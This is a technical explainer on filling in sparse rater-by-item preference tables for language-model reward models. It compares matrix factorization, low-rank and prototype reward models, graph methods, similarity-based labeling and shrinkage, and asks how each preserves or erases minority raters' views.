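# Using modeled individual raters to fill in and extend preference data for language models

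## The table of raters and items, and why most of it is empty

Preference data are records of which texts people liked better. The companies and laboratories that build large language models collect them because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but almost anyone can choose between two answers. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training models from human feedback, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different commercial model, and asks which is better. One person's choice between them is a preference judgment, and the person who makes it is a rater. An item is whatever the rater judges, such as a pair of poems, a single response or a forum comment.

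Developers use these judgments to train a reward model, which gives any response a score for how much people would probably like it. The usual bridge between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, set out in its standard form:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Here r is the score. The chance that one response is preferred over the other depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance, and if one is higher by 1, it has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the collected judgments as likely as possible. The developer then tunes the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for becoming too different from the model it started as.

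A single score for everybody is a compromise that hides how raters differ. Suppose 70 of 100 raters choose A and 30 choose B. A's best-fitting score is higher than B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, whether all 100 raters were wavering or 30 of them would choose B every time. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) criticize reward models with a single output for merging users who want different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Diverging Preferences*, traced most of the disagreements they examined to factors such as vague tasks and response style rather than carelessness, which makes this merging matter more. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, also found that reward-model scores tracked average human ratings less closely on the responses that divided raters most.

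Keeping track of individual raters starts with a rater-by-item table, which has one row per rater and one column per item. In this small invented example, five raters choose between response A and response B for five prompts.

| Rater | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | | A | | A | |
| Bo | A | | A | | |
| Chen | | A | | | A |
| Dana | A | | A | | |
| Elif | | | | | B |

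Nine of the 25 cells hold a judgment. Imputation and augmentation can both add more without asking people further questions. In imputation, a model fills a real rater's empty cell, for example by predicting what Elif would have chosen on pair 1. Augmentation adds judgments beyond the original table, usually as new rows from simulated raters, such as a language model instructed to answer as a 60-year-old teacher would. An imputed judgment has a right answer because we could in principle ask Elif. A simulated rater has no real choices to compare with, so we can check its judgments only against those of people it is supposed to resemble.

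Elif may be a minority rater, someone whose judgments regularly differ from those of most raters. A minority rater need not belong to a demographic minority. The central question about both operations is whether the added judgments preserve the views of people like Elif or replace them with those of the most common kind of rater.

People add judgments for different reasons, and the harm from wrong ones differs too. Training a reward model takes a great many judgments, and predicting them costs less than paying raters. Finding out what a group thinks takes many judgments of the same item, but *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that most annotation projects use only three to five raters per conversation. Three raters drawn at random will miss a view held by one person in five about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). A developer who wants a model to suit one person needs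 more examples of that person's preferences, and a handful may mislead. For example, Yu and colleagues show a rater who preferred a neutral restatement for one prompt and a narrative full of context for another.

### What the existing tables look like

A table of raters and items requires a record of who judged what, and many preference datasets lack one. Anthropic's HH dataset, an early and widely used collection, has 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters but does not identify who made each one. Much of the evidence on imputation and simulated raters comes from six datasets that do distinguish individual raters, and these differ enormously in how much of the table they fill.

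The densest table is DICES-350. Aroyo and colleagues had 123 raters in the United States judge the safety of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Every rater judged every conversation, so all 123 × 350 = 43,050 cells are filled.

PRISM lies near the other extreme. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, 1,396 of whom held conversations with 21 language models. Each participant typed an opening prompt, received responses from up to four models, and rated each response on a slider, recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, which supplied two responses per turn. This produced 68,371 scored responses. A table with a row for each of the 1,396 participants and a column for each response has about 95.4 million cells,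 of which one in 1,396, or 0.07%, holds a score.

Each column of PRISM's table contains exactly one judgment, so the fraction of cells filled is one over the number of raters. Recruiting more people on the same plan would lower that fraction.

In PRISM no two people judged the same response, which rules out methods that identify items only by number. The simplest recommender systems work this way: if two viewers agreed on films 12 and 40, the system uses one viewer's opinion of film 77 to predict the other's. Suppose such a method gives each rater i a list of numbers u and each item j a list v, and predicts the judgment as their product u·v. If only one rater judged item j, then for almost any u there is a v that reproduces that judgment exactly, so the data do not constrain the prediction for anyone else. A method for PRISM therefore has to use the content of the items. The prompts do overlap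 in subject. When Kirk and colleagues grouped them into topics such as abortion, job search and cooking, each topic contained prompts from people of varied backgrounds.

MultiPref, POPQUORN and Infinity-Chat fall in between. In MultiPref, as *ResponseRank* (2025) describes it, 227 raters judged 10,461 pairs of responses. Two experts and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair, so 4 of every 227 cells are full, or 1.8%. *ResponseRank* then keeps one of the four judgments at random for training, to imitate how developers typically collect such data. With one judgment per pair, the share of raters who prefer response A is always 0% or 100%, so the data cannot show disagreement over any single pair.

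Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, built POPQUORN from samples that matched the US population on sex, age and race. In its offensiveness task, each participant rated 50 Reddit comments from 1 to 5, and in its politeness task, participants rated emails. Agreement on offensiveness was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For Infinity-Chat, Jiang and colleagues took the opposite approach to PRISM's and collected 25 judgments on each of a small number of items, all responses to open-ended requests such as writing a metaphor about time.

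The sixth dataset, Community Alignment, is the largest and the emptiest. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose the best of four responses, over conversations of two to four turns.

| Dataset | One judgment is | Raters | Items | Judgments | Per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
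| DICES-350 | safety of a conversation | 123 | 350 | 43,050 | 350 |
| MultiPref | choice within a pair | 227 | 10,461 | 41,844 | about 184 |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | rating of a comment | 262 | 1,500 | 13,036 | 50 |
| POPQUORN, politeness | rating of an email | 506 | 3,718 | 25,042 | about 49 |
| Infinity-Chat | rating of a response, or choice within a pair | 2,296 | 750 responses, 500 pairs | 31,250 | about 14 |
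| Community Alignment | choice among four responses | 3,603 | 2,582 prompts with 10 or more raters, plus raters' own | 233,319 | 67 (median) |
| PRISM | score for a response | 1,396 | 68,371 | 68,371 | about 49 |

Community Alignment was designed to make raters overlap. Its 1,146 prepared prompts were written in English and translated into the other languages. Raters began with these prompts and later wrote their own, and every turn after the first used a prompt that the rater wrote. Zhang and colleagues count 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters. That is more than 1,146, so they must be counting the French and Italian versions of a prompt as separate items. The columns for these 2,582 prompts hold at least 25,820 judgments, or 11% of the total. The share cannot exceed half, because every conversation has at least two turns, and it is probably well below that. The median rater completed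 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, which suggests that first turns make up roughly 40% of the data, and only some first turns used a prepared prompt. So most of Community Alignment probably resembles PRISM, with an added block of shared prompts. With a column for each separate item, its table is even emptier than PRISM's. At least half of the judgments are alone in their columns, so at most 2 cells in every 3,603, or 0.06%, can be full. The shared block is sparse too, since a French prompt with exactly ten raters has judgments from only 2% of the 505 French participants.

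Filling in empty cells cannot recover views that none of the responses in the table express. Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four responses from each of 21 language models. They looked in each set for at least one response that expressed traditional values, or at least one that put economic and physical security first, and found none in 60–80% of cases. If a rater wants a religious answer to a question about grief but sees four secular ones, their judgment reveals very little about that preference. For Community Alignment, the team therefore told the model to write responses that represented diverse values. PRISM's responses came from models answering independently, so its imputed scores cover the same narrow range of views.

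### Why a cell is empty

What a model may infer about an empty cell depends on how the cell came to be empty. Statisticians distinguish three cases.

In the simplest case, called "missing completely at random", the chance of a blank is the same whoever the rater is and whatever the judgment would have been. Zhang and colleagues produced a clean example in a separate survey of 15,000 people, each of whom saw 20 prompts drawn at random from 60. Two thirds of that table is empty, and the filled third is a fair sample of the rest. Technical failures in PRISM come close to this case. If a model crashed or took longer than 30 seconds, the participant saw fewer responses. These blanks were not completely random, because slow models will have lost more judgments than fast ones.

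Often the chance that a rating is missing depends only on information in the record. The standard name for this, "missing at random", is confusing. The later turns of a PRISM conversation work this way by design: whether a participant judged a model's second answer depended on the score that participant gave its first. Analysts can account for this because the scores are in the data. Age can also affect which ratings are missing. Raters over 55 had so much trouble with the Community Alignment software that they needed help by video call, and many of their annotations arrived late or incomplete. Comparing raters within that age group deals with the problem if those who finished think like those who gave up, but analysts can't check this assumption without the missing ratings.

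The damaging case is "missing not at random", in which the chance of a blank depends on the missing judgment itself, even after accounting for everything in the record. Suppose 20 of 100 raters find a comment offensive, but ten of those 20 are upset enough to skip it, while the other 90 raters answer. Only 10 of the 90 recorded judgments are then "offensive", or 11% instead of the true 20%. A model trained on those judgments will fill the ten blanks with about one "offensive" and nine "fine", and all nine "fine" entries will be wrong. The standard check, which tests whether the model can predict real judgments hidden from it, would not catch the error because the hidden judgments come from the same 90 people who answered.

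Quality control can produce this kind of gap too. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 DICES-350 raters for poor work, some because they finished suspiciously fast and some because they gave every conversation the same label. If those 19 rows were kept but left blank, the table would be 85% full. Most people who give 350 identical answers are presumably not reading, but experts had called more than 40% of the conversations benign, and a rater with a very high threshold for "unsafe" could honestly have called the rest safe too. Filtering raters by their judgments will remove that person along with the careless ones.

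PRISM's ratings are probably missing partly by chance and partly for reasons related to what the ratings would have been. People wrote about what mattered to them, and someone who would never raise abortion with a chatbot may judge answers about abortion differently from those who did. The table can't show whether they do, because those ratings are missing.

### Three standards for keeping minority views

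"Keeping minority views" can mean several things, and a method may succeed at one while failing at another. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement among raters, describes models that predict the judgments of individual raters, of demographic groups, or the whole spread of judgments on an item, and each aim suggests its own test.

A filled table meets the shares standard if, for every item, the right proportion of raters gave each judgment. That proportion is called a soft label. If 20% of people prefer B, then 20% of the item's column should be B, regardless of which raters those cells belong to. This may be enough for training an ordinary reward model, since a single score can't reflect anything finer than the shares.

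The person standard requires each judgment to be right for the rater whose row it is in. Anyone who wants a model to suit Elif needs this standard, and it is the most direct test of whether a minority rater's view has been preserved. Perfect accuracy is impossible because people are not fully consistent. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which raters answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

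Under the group standard, the average for each group must be right. After adjusting for age, gender and education, Pei and Jurgens found that Black participants rated the same comments about 0.29 points more offensive on the five-point scale than White participants did. A filled table that removed this gap would mislead anyone using it to learn what Black readers think. Even if it preserved the gap, the table could still be wrong about most individuals, because, as Xu and Jurgens warn, group membership does not reliably predict how a particular member will judge.

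A table with every cell right meets all three standards, but one with some wrong cells can meet some and fail others. Suppose, for example, that among the five raters from the beginning, Elif would choose B on every pair and the other four would always choose A. Here is one way to fill the table, with the imputed judgments in brackets.

| Rater | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
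| Ana | (B) | A | (A) | A | (A) |
| Bo | A | (B) | A | (A) | (A) |
| Chen | (A) | A | (B) | (A) | A |
| Dana | A | (A) | A | (B) | (A) |
| Elif | (A) | (A) | (A) | (A) | B |

Every column has one B and four As, as in the true data, so the table fully meets the shares standard. But all four of Elif's imputed judgments are wrong. The table now shows five people who each dissent once, when in fact Elif always dissents and the others never do.

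Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. This filling gets 8 of the 16 imputed cells right, while writing A in all 16 gets 12 right. A cautious method would fill the cells in roughly that second way, because it relies on the average of all raters when it knows little about someone (statisticians call this shrinkage), and Elif has given only one judgment. But the all-A filling leaves no B on four of the five pairs, and both fillings get all four of Elif's imputed cells wrong.

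Group averages can hide the same mistake. Suppose Dana and Elif are the only raters over 55. The completed table correctly gives Elif a B on pairs 1 and 3, but on pairs 2 and 4 it gives the B to Dana and an A to Elif. All the remaining cells are A. Each pair still has one B, and the over-55s still choose B half the time on every pair, as they should, even though Elif's real opinion of pairs 2 and 4 is in Dana's row.

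## Models that fill empty cells from other raters' answers

To predict what Elif would choose on pair 1, a model uses the answers of people who did judge it. Some methods use only the record of who chose what. Others also use the text of the prompts and responses, so they can use answers to similar pairs as well.

### Matrix factorization

Matrix factorization is the u·v method that cannot work on PRISM. To predict a judgment, it multiplies rater i's short list of numbers by item j's, entry by entry, and adds up the results. A computer starts from random numbers and adjusts them to make this total as small as possible:

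$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{\text{filled cells}} (R_{ij} - u_i \cdot v_j)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(\sum_i |u_i|^2 + \sum_j |v_j|^2\Big)$$

R is the real judgment, so the first part measures the error on the filled cells. The second part penalizes large numbers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, long enough lists can reproduce every filled cell exactly and still be useless for predicting the empty ones.

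The five raters from the invented table make an example small enough to solve by hand. We write A as 1 and B as −1, give each rater and each pair a single number, and leave out the penalty for now.

1. Set Chen's number to 1. (The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every rater's number and halving every pair's changes no product.)
2. Chen chose A on pairs 2 and 5, so both pairs get the number 1.
3. Elif chose B on pair 5, so Elif's number is −1.
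4. Ana chose A on pair 2, so Ana's number is 1. Ana also chose A on pair 4, so pair 4 gets 1.
5. Elif's predicted judgment is −1 × 1 = −1 on both pair 2 and pair 4, which means B.

Both predictions are right, since Elif would choose B every time, but they are right by luck. With only one number per rater, any two of these linked raters must either always agree or always disagree, so a single disagreement with Chen makes Elif the opposite of Chen on every pair. If Elif had rejected A on pair 5 for a reason specific to that pair, the same calculation would have filled two cells incorrectly.

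Elif's predicted answers on pairs 1 and 3 depend on the random starting numbers. Only Bo and Dana judged these pairs, both always chose A, and neither judged anything else. Setting the numbers for both raters and both pairs to 1 fits their judgments perfectly, but so does setting all four to −1. The model predicts B for Elif in the first case and A in the second. Matrix factorization needs a chain of shared items between the rater and the cell it is filling, and PRISM has no such chains.

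The penalty weakens predictions that rest on long chains. With λ = 0.1, Elif's values shrink from −1 to −0.91 for pair 5, −0.86 for pair 2 and −0.81 for pair 4. Many systems subtract the average judgment first and factorize only what remains. A heavy penalty then leaves little except the average, which fills Elif's row with A.

Jung and Lease (2012), in *Inferring Missing Relevance Judgments from Crowd Workers via Probabilistic Matrix Factorization*, were early to apply the method to paid crowd workers. Their data came from 762 real workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who had judged whether documents were relevant to search queries. The table had 19,033 items and 89,624 judgments, so 0.6% of its cells were full. The model used 30 numbers for each worker and each item, or about 594,000 in total. With fewer than 90,000 judgments to fit them to, the result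 depends heavily on the penalty.

Jung and Lease filled in the empty cells to get a better majority vote. Measured against 1,000 expert judgments, the majority vote was right 60.3% of the time using only the real judgments and 64.3% using the completed table. Expectation maximization, an older method that estimates each worker's error pattern and corrects for it, reached 64.4% without completing the table. When Jung and Lease used other expert judgments to drop inaccurate workers and weight the rest, the vote was right 75.0% of the time with the original table and 67.3% with the completed one. This may be because filling in the table makes workers look more alike, so there is less to gain from distinguishing accurate workers from inaccurate ones.

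These figures don't measure whether a filled cell matched what that worker would have answered. Jung and Lease also replaced the real judgments with fitted ones. That makes sense for someone who regards dissent as error, but anyone trying to preserve minority views would need to keep the real judgments.

Neural collaborative filtering feeds the two lists into a small neural network instead of multiplying them, so it can fit patterns that a plain product can't. *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions* (2023) used it to fill tables of annotations, alongside a variant of matrix factorization and a model that takes text as input. The neural version still identifies an item only by its ID number, so a response that nobody has judged gets an essentially random list.

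### Models that read the items

The simplest way to use the text is to share one encoder among all raters. An encoder is a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. Each rater has a separate output layer that converts the list into a prediction of that person's judgment. The model trains only on filled cells, each of which updates the encoder and the output layer of the rater who filled it. It can then predict Elif's judgment of a new comment. But if the encoder produces 4,096 numbers, each output layer has 4,096 weights to learn, and a PRISM participant supplies only about 49 scores to learn them from.

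Low-rank reward models cut this down to a handful of weights per person. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, began with the same factorization as above, with one list per rater and one per item. They could not store a list for every item because any prompt with any response is an item, so they computed the item's list from its text. In the notation of Eldagla and colleagues, the score that rater u gives to response y for prompt x is:

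$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V w_u$$

Here e(x,y) is the encoder's list, which had 4,096 numbers in these experiments. V is a grid with K columns that all raters share. Each column is a direction along which responses can score high or low, such as level of detail. Multiplying e by V gives the response K scores, and the K weights in w set how much each score counts for this rater. With K = 5, V has 20,480 numbers, but each rater adds only five.

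The Bradley–Terry formula, applied to these scores instead of the shared ones, gives the probability that this rater prefers one response to another. Suppose there are two directions, detail and warmth, and response A scores 2 on detail and 0 on warmth, while response B scores 0 and 1. If Ana's weights are 0.7 for detail and 0.3 for warmth, A gets 1.4 and B gets 0.3, so Ana has a 75% probability of choosing A. If Elif's weights are 0.2 and 0.8, A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.8, so Elif has a 40% probability of choosing A.

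Training fits V and every rater's weights together. Bose and colleagues average the error within each rater before summing across raters, so a rater with 10 comparisons counts as much as one with 200. For a new rater, they freeze V and fit only that rater's weights, which takes few judgments.

LoRe's best results came from constructed users in PersonalLLM, a collection of prompts with responses scored by ten reward models. Each user's preferences are a randomly weighted average of the ten models' scores. With 45 comparisons from each of 1,000 users and 9 from each of 1,000 new ones, LoRe predicted 93.8% of choices in the most diverse setting, compared with 86.4% for a single model shared by all users. The test suits LoRe well because the method assumes that users' preferences have exactly this weighted-average form.

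The real raters were 40 workers who had chosen between summaries of Reddit posts in the TL;DR dataset. Bose and colleagues trained on 20 of them and treated the other 20 as newcomers with 50 comparisons each. With 100 comparisons per training worker, LoRe reached 65.6% and the shared model 60.0%. With 150, they reached 66.5% and 63.7%, which halved the gap. On PRISM, the reported scores were 71.0% for LoRe and 62.5% for the shared model, but a bug in the data preparation affected LoRe's published results.

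### Raters with opposite tastes

LoRe requires each rater's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. Suppose there is only one shared direction, and it measures length. A rater who likes long answers needs a positive weight on it, and one who likes short answers needs a negative weight. But LoRe only allows a weight of 1 on a single direction, so both raters get the same prediction for every pair. Even if the weights didn't have to add up to 1, a non-negative weight could change the strength of the preference for long answers but not reverse it.

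Eldagla and colleagues tested this on 60 constructed raters who liked some traits and disliked others. With one direction, LoRe correctly predicted 50.9% of choices, about chance, while their own model, which allows negative weights, predicted 89.0%. With two directions, LoRe rose to 88.8% because its second direction could be the first one reversed.

So the restriction still allows opposite tastes, but the model needs an extra column to represent them. This matters little when many raters disagree about the same quality. But if only three people in 100 prefer short answers, a reversed column lowers the error for just those three, and a developer who chooses K by overall accuracy may never add it. Without the restriction, a negative weight could represent one person's reversed preference even if no one else shared it.

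Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, used the same kind of product with signed weights. They constructed 120 raters around six pairs of opposites, for example people who valued honesty and disliked helpfulness and people with the reverse taste. Because the opposing judgments cancelled out, a shared model did no better than chance. The signed model still learned from them, and after a few dozen judgments from a new constructed rater, it predicted that rater's choices about as well as it had for a population whose raters agreed more. In that population, adapting to the individual hardly helped for two of the three new raters tried, because the average taste already described them.

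*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes raters by position rather than by weights on scores. In its first version, each rater has an ideal point in the same space as the responses and prefers responses closer to it. The chance of choosing one response over another depends on the difference between their squared distances from that point. Each ideal point is a weighted average of K shared points, called prototypes, so adding a new rater again requires estimating only K weights. A second version lets the ideal depend on the prompt, which would suit someone who wants short recipes but long medical explanations.

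The weights in these averages can't be negative either, so a model with three prototypes has to place every rater inside the triangle they form. Someone whose taste lies outside it is placed near the edge, and the model treats their preferences as milder than they are. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL does not generalize to such people. LoRe has the same limit, since each rater's reward is a weighted average of the shared columns. Training places prototypes and columns where they reduce the total error most, so the people left outside will usually be those with rare tastes.

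Chen and colleagues also prove that the number of judgments needed per rater grows with K rather than with D, the length of the encoder's list. The proof covers a simplified linear version and requires on the order of D² raters. For a list of 1,000 numbers, that is roughly a million people, while PRISM has 1,396. The experimental results are more encouraging, but mainly for constructed raters. In a version of TL;DR where a majority always prefers the longer summary and a minority the shorter one, PAL reached 92.8% for the raters it trained on and 91.6% for new raters with ten judgments each. A shared model reached 58.9% and 55.4%.

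On Pick-a-Pic, in which real people chose between generated images, PAL scored 70.5% and the best earlier model scored 68.0%. The gain may not come from modeling individual taste, because PAL beat earlier models even with K = 1, when all raters share one ideal. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict rating instructions made the raters in such datasets too uniform.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) reran both methods alongside a shared model and their own method, VRF. They retrained a small language model throughout, whereas Bose and colleagues had kept the encoder frozen. The figures are percentages of choices predicted correctly, averaged over familiar and new raters.

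| Model | PersonalLLM, most diverse (constructed) | TL;DR, 150 comparisons per rater (real) | PRISM (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by everyone | 90.4 | 60.9 | 60.1 |
| PAL | 89.0 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 89.0 | 61.7 | 60.0 |
| VRF | 95.3 | 62.9 | 61.8 |

LoRe and PAL did worse than the shared model even on constructed users, and on real ones their gains were under one point. VRF did better, though only by 1.7 points on PRISM. It represents each rater by a spread of possible tastes, which is wide if the rater's judgments are few or inconsistent. It also shrinks its estimates of raters toward several shared centers instead of one. When Lee and colleagues replaced these with a single center, accuracy fell from 61.8% to 60.2% on PRISM and from 95.3% to 91.7% on PersonalLLM. Shrinking the estimate of Elif's tastes toward the nearest of several centers would distort it less than shrinking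 it toward the average of everyone, as long as one of the centers lies near people like Elif.

### Passing judgments along a graph

Two raters with the same taste may have rated none of the same items. Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *CoPL*, give an example with three users who think alike. The first judges pairs (a, b) and (c, d), the second (c, d) and (e, f), and the third (e, f) and (g, h). The first and third users share no pairs, but each shares one with the second. Matrix factorization can also use such a chain, as it did when Ana's choice on pair 4 helped predict Elif's, but CoPL builds the chain into the model itself.

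The method builds a graph with a point for every rater and every response. A positive line joins a rater to each response they preferred, and a negative line joins them to each one they rejected. Every point starts with a list of random numbers. In each round, the method updates every rater's list using the lists of the responses connected to that rater, treating positive and negative lines separately, and updates the responses' lists in the same way. After two rounds, information from Chen has reached Elif through pair 5. A response's score for a rater is the product of their two lists, and training adjusts the whole process until preferred responses score higher than rejected ones.

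This graph model can fill a table but can't score a new response, because a new response has no lines in the graph. Choi and colleagues therefore train a language model as a second stage. It reads the text, and the rater's list determines which of eight small sets of add-on weights it uses. A new rater gets a weighted average of existing raters' lists, with more weight on those whose predicted choices match the new rater's. Because the list is built this way, a new rater has to resemble some mixture of people already in the graph.

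All of CoPL's tests used constructed users, 10,000 in each test. In one dataset, half the users preferred long summaries and half preferred short ones, with eight judgments per user. CoPL predicted 96.6% of choices correctly, while a model shared by all users predicted 49.6%. PAL had scored above 90% in its own test on long and short summaries but scored 50.1% here, so it may need more than eight judgments per person to tell the groups apart.

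A harder dataset had one group that valued helpfulness and one that valued honesty, which often led to the same choice. CoPL's overall accuracy there was only two points higher than the shared model's, 63.8% to 61.8%. CoPL did better on pairs that split the groups, at 56.9% to 49.9%, but worse on pairs where both groups agreed, at 71.2% to 74.5%. Overall accuracy therefore obscures most of the gain on the pairs that split the groups, which is the difference that matters most to a minority rater.

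Choi and colleagues also tested unequal groups, with splits of up to nine to one. Accuracy on the summaries held steady for both groups. On helpfulness and honesty, it rose for the larger group and fell for the smaller one. The researchers point out that shared opinions make the minority harder to distinguish. Real minority raters agree with everyone else about much, so the helpfulness and honesty results are probably the better guide to accuracy for them.

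One experiment tested imputation itself. The graph model correctly predicted 84.8% of hidden judgments in the two-group data and 90.0% in a four-group version. The team then filled the tables with these predictions and trained the second-stage model on the filled tables. Its accuracy was slightly lower than without imputed judgments, dropping from 63.8% to 62.8% with two groups and from 62.6% to 62.3% with four.

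CoPL depends on overlap between raters. On PRISM, its graph would split into 1,396 disconnected pieces, one per participant. Choi and colleagues suggest connecting responses with similar text but leave that for later work.

### Copying from similar raters

*SimLabel* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, AAAI 2026) fills a rater's empty cells from the raters who most resemble that person. A separate model for each rater predicts the probability of every possible label.

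1. Compute Cohen's kappa for every two raters. Kappa measures agreement between two people on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha.
2. For an item that rater k has not judged, take the models of the raters who did judge it. Weight each model's predicted probabilities by that rater's kappa with k, and add them up. The result is a soft label in which raters similar to k count for more.
3. Train k's model to match this soft label.
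4. Compute a confidence score for the soft label. If it passes a threshold, write the most likely label into the table as k's judgment and compute the kappas again.

The confidence score multiplies the largest probability by a measure of how concentrated all the probabilities are:

$$c = \max(\bar{p}) \times \left(1 - \frac{H(\bar{p})}{\log N}\right)$$

N is the number of possible labels. H is the entropy, which is 0 when all the probability lies on one label and log N when it is spread evenly. A threshold of 0.6 worked best in the experiments.

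Zhang and colleagues tested their method on labels from real annotators by adding it to three existing models of individual annotators. In AMER2, ten graduate students labeled emotions in 2,311 video clips, and between 76% and 91% of each student's cells were empty. Soft labels raised the strongest model's accuracy from 86% to 88%, and adding the confidence step raised it to 90%. STREET, a dataset of impressions of city scenes, had no missing labels, so they deleted 40% at random. Their method then raised accuracy in predicting how happy a place seemed from 52% to 60%. Labels deleted this way are missing completely at random, which is the mildest form of missing data.

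The confidence filter probably drops minority judgments first. With two options, the confidence score reaches 0.6 only when the soft label puts about 93% or more on one of them. Suppose five people judged an item that Elif did not. One thinks like Elif and has a kappa of 0.6 with her, while the other four are in the majority and have a kappa of 0.1 each. If the weights add up to 1, the like-minded rater gets 0.6 and the other four share 0.4. If the like-minded rater chose B and the others chose A, the soft label is 60% B, which is the right answer for Elif, but the confidence is only 0.02, so the cell stays empty. If all five chose A, confidence is high and the filter writes A into Elif's row.

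Elif's row then fills mainly with judgments that match the majority's. The next round of kappas includes those cells, so Elif looks more like the majority, and the majority gets more weight in Elif's later soft labels. The filter keeps doubtful guesses out of the table, as intended, but the guesses it lets through are a biased sample. The effect is a little weaker for emotion labels, because when the disagreement is between just two of the eight options, 80% on one label is enough to pass.

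The published results can't confirm or refute this, because they give accuracy by annotator and not by whether a judgment went against the majority. In AMER, an earlier dataset from the same line of work, three annotators labeled almost every clip, and their labels were by far the hardest to predict. Prediction accuracy improved most for these three, in one case from 40% to 57%, even though they had practically no empty cells to fill, so imputed judgments in their own rows can't explain the improvement.

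### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mostly on whether raters share items. For PRISM, the only options are methods that read text and need no overlap, and the rerun by Lee and colleagues gives little reason to expect much from them there. MultiPref has four raters per pair, which is enough overlap for matrix factorization or CoPL. It is a poor fit for SimLabel, because two raters with about 184 judgments each would share only three pairs on average if pairs were assigned at random, and a kappa based on three pairs is nearly meaningless. By the same calculation, two annotators in AMER2 share about 100 clips.

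The judgment counts below are the ones used in the experiments above, so they don't show the minimum each method needs.

| Method | Must raters share items? | Judgments per rater in tests | Must the model read the items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | Yes, at least through a chain of other raters | 118 on average (real) | No |
| Neural collaborative filtering | Yes, at least through a chain of other raters | Not covered above | No |
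| Shared encoder, one output per rater | No | Not covered above; the most weights to learn per rater | Yes |
| LoRe | No | 45 (constructed), 100–150 (real); 9–50 for new raters | Yes |
| PAL | No | 10 for new raters (constructed) | Yes |
| CoPL | Yes, at least through a chain of other raters | 8–16 (constructed) | Only to score new responses |
| SimLabel | Yes, and enough of them to compute a kappa for every two raters | 201–557 (real) | Yes |

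## What filling the empty cells does to minority views

Even after training on everyone's answers, a model usually can't predict with certainty what Elif would choose on pair 1. It may give A a 60% chance, or predict that Elif would score a response at 55 out of 100. The developer still has to enter a definite value in the cell, which can be an average, the most likely answer or a random draw. This choice affects how much dissent remains in the completed data.

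### Pulling raters toward the average

Suppose raters score responses from 0 to 100, and one rater's scores average 20 points below everyone else's. If the rater has given only five scores, part of that gap is probably luck, since those five responses may have been unusually bad. Shrinkage therefore keeps only a fraction w of the gap:

$$w = \frac{t}{t + s/n}$$

Here t is the variance of raters' true averages, s is the noise variance of a single judgment, and n is the number of judgments. If t = 100 and s = 900, raters' true averages typically lie 10 points from the overall average, and single scores typically lie 30 points from the rater's own true average. After 5 judgments, w is 0.36 and the model fills the rater's empty cells at 7.1 points below average; after 50, w is 0.85 and it fills them at 16.9 points below.

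If true averages follow a bell curve, 7.1 is the best single guess after five judgments, because the many raters who look 20 points below average after five scores are really 7.1 points below on average. But a few of them really are 20 points below. For a rater whose true gap is g, the expected squared error of the shrunken estimate is:

$$(1-w)^2 g^2 + w^2 \frac{s}{n}$$

The first term comes from pulling the estimate for the rater toward the average, and the second is the remaining noise. With five judgments, the three possible estimates compare as follows.

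| True gap | Error using the overall average | Error using the rater's own average | Error using shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 180 | 23 |
| 10 | 100 | 180 | 64 |
| 20 | 400 | 180 | 188 |
| 30 | 900 | 180 | 395 |

Shrinkage is more accurate than the rater's own average as long as the true gap between the rater and the overall average is smaller than √(2t + s/n), which is 19.5 points here. About 5% of raters have a larger gap, so shrinkage makes their estimates less accurate while improving those of the other 95%. For that 5%, shrinkage is still much more accurate than entering the overall average in all their cells.

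*Shrink Responsibly* (2026), a review of these methods in economics, finds that the standard model is well suited to improving average accuracy as long as outliers do not have larger standard errors. Raters who make fewer judgments have larger standard errors, so this condition fails if the people with unusual views also made the fewest judgments.

Shrinkage also makes raters look more alike than they are. In the example, their true averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, but the shrunken estimates have one of only 6. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) describes a correction, derived by Louis in 1984, that stretches the estimates until their spread matches that of the true averages. It would move our rater from 7.1 to 12.0 points below average, but raise the average squared error from 64 to 80. The correction matches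 only the mean and variance, so it can work badly when the true distribution is skewed, as it would be with a few strong dissenters and a tightly bunched majority.

Neural networks can shrink estimates of individual raters toward the group without using this formula. For example, *QuMAB* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2025) uses a layer shared by all raters, partly to keep any one rater's representation from drifting too far from the group.

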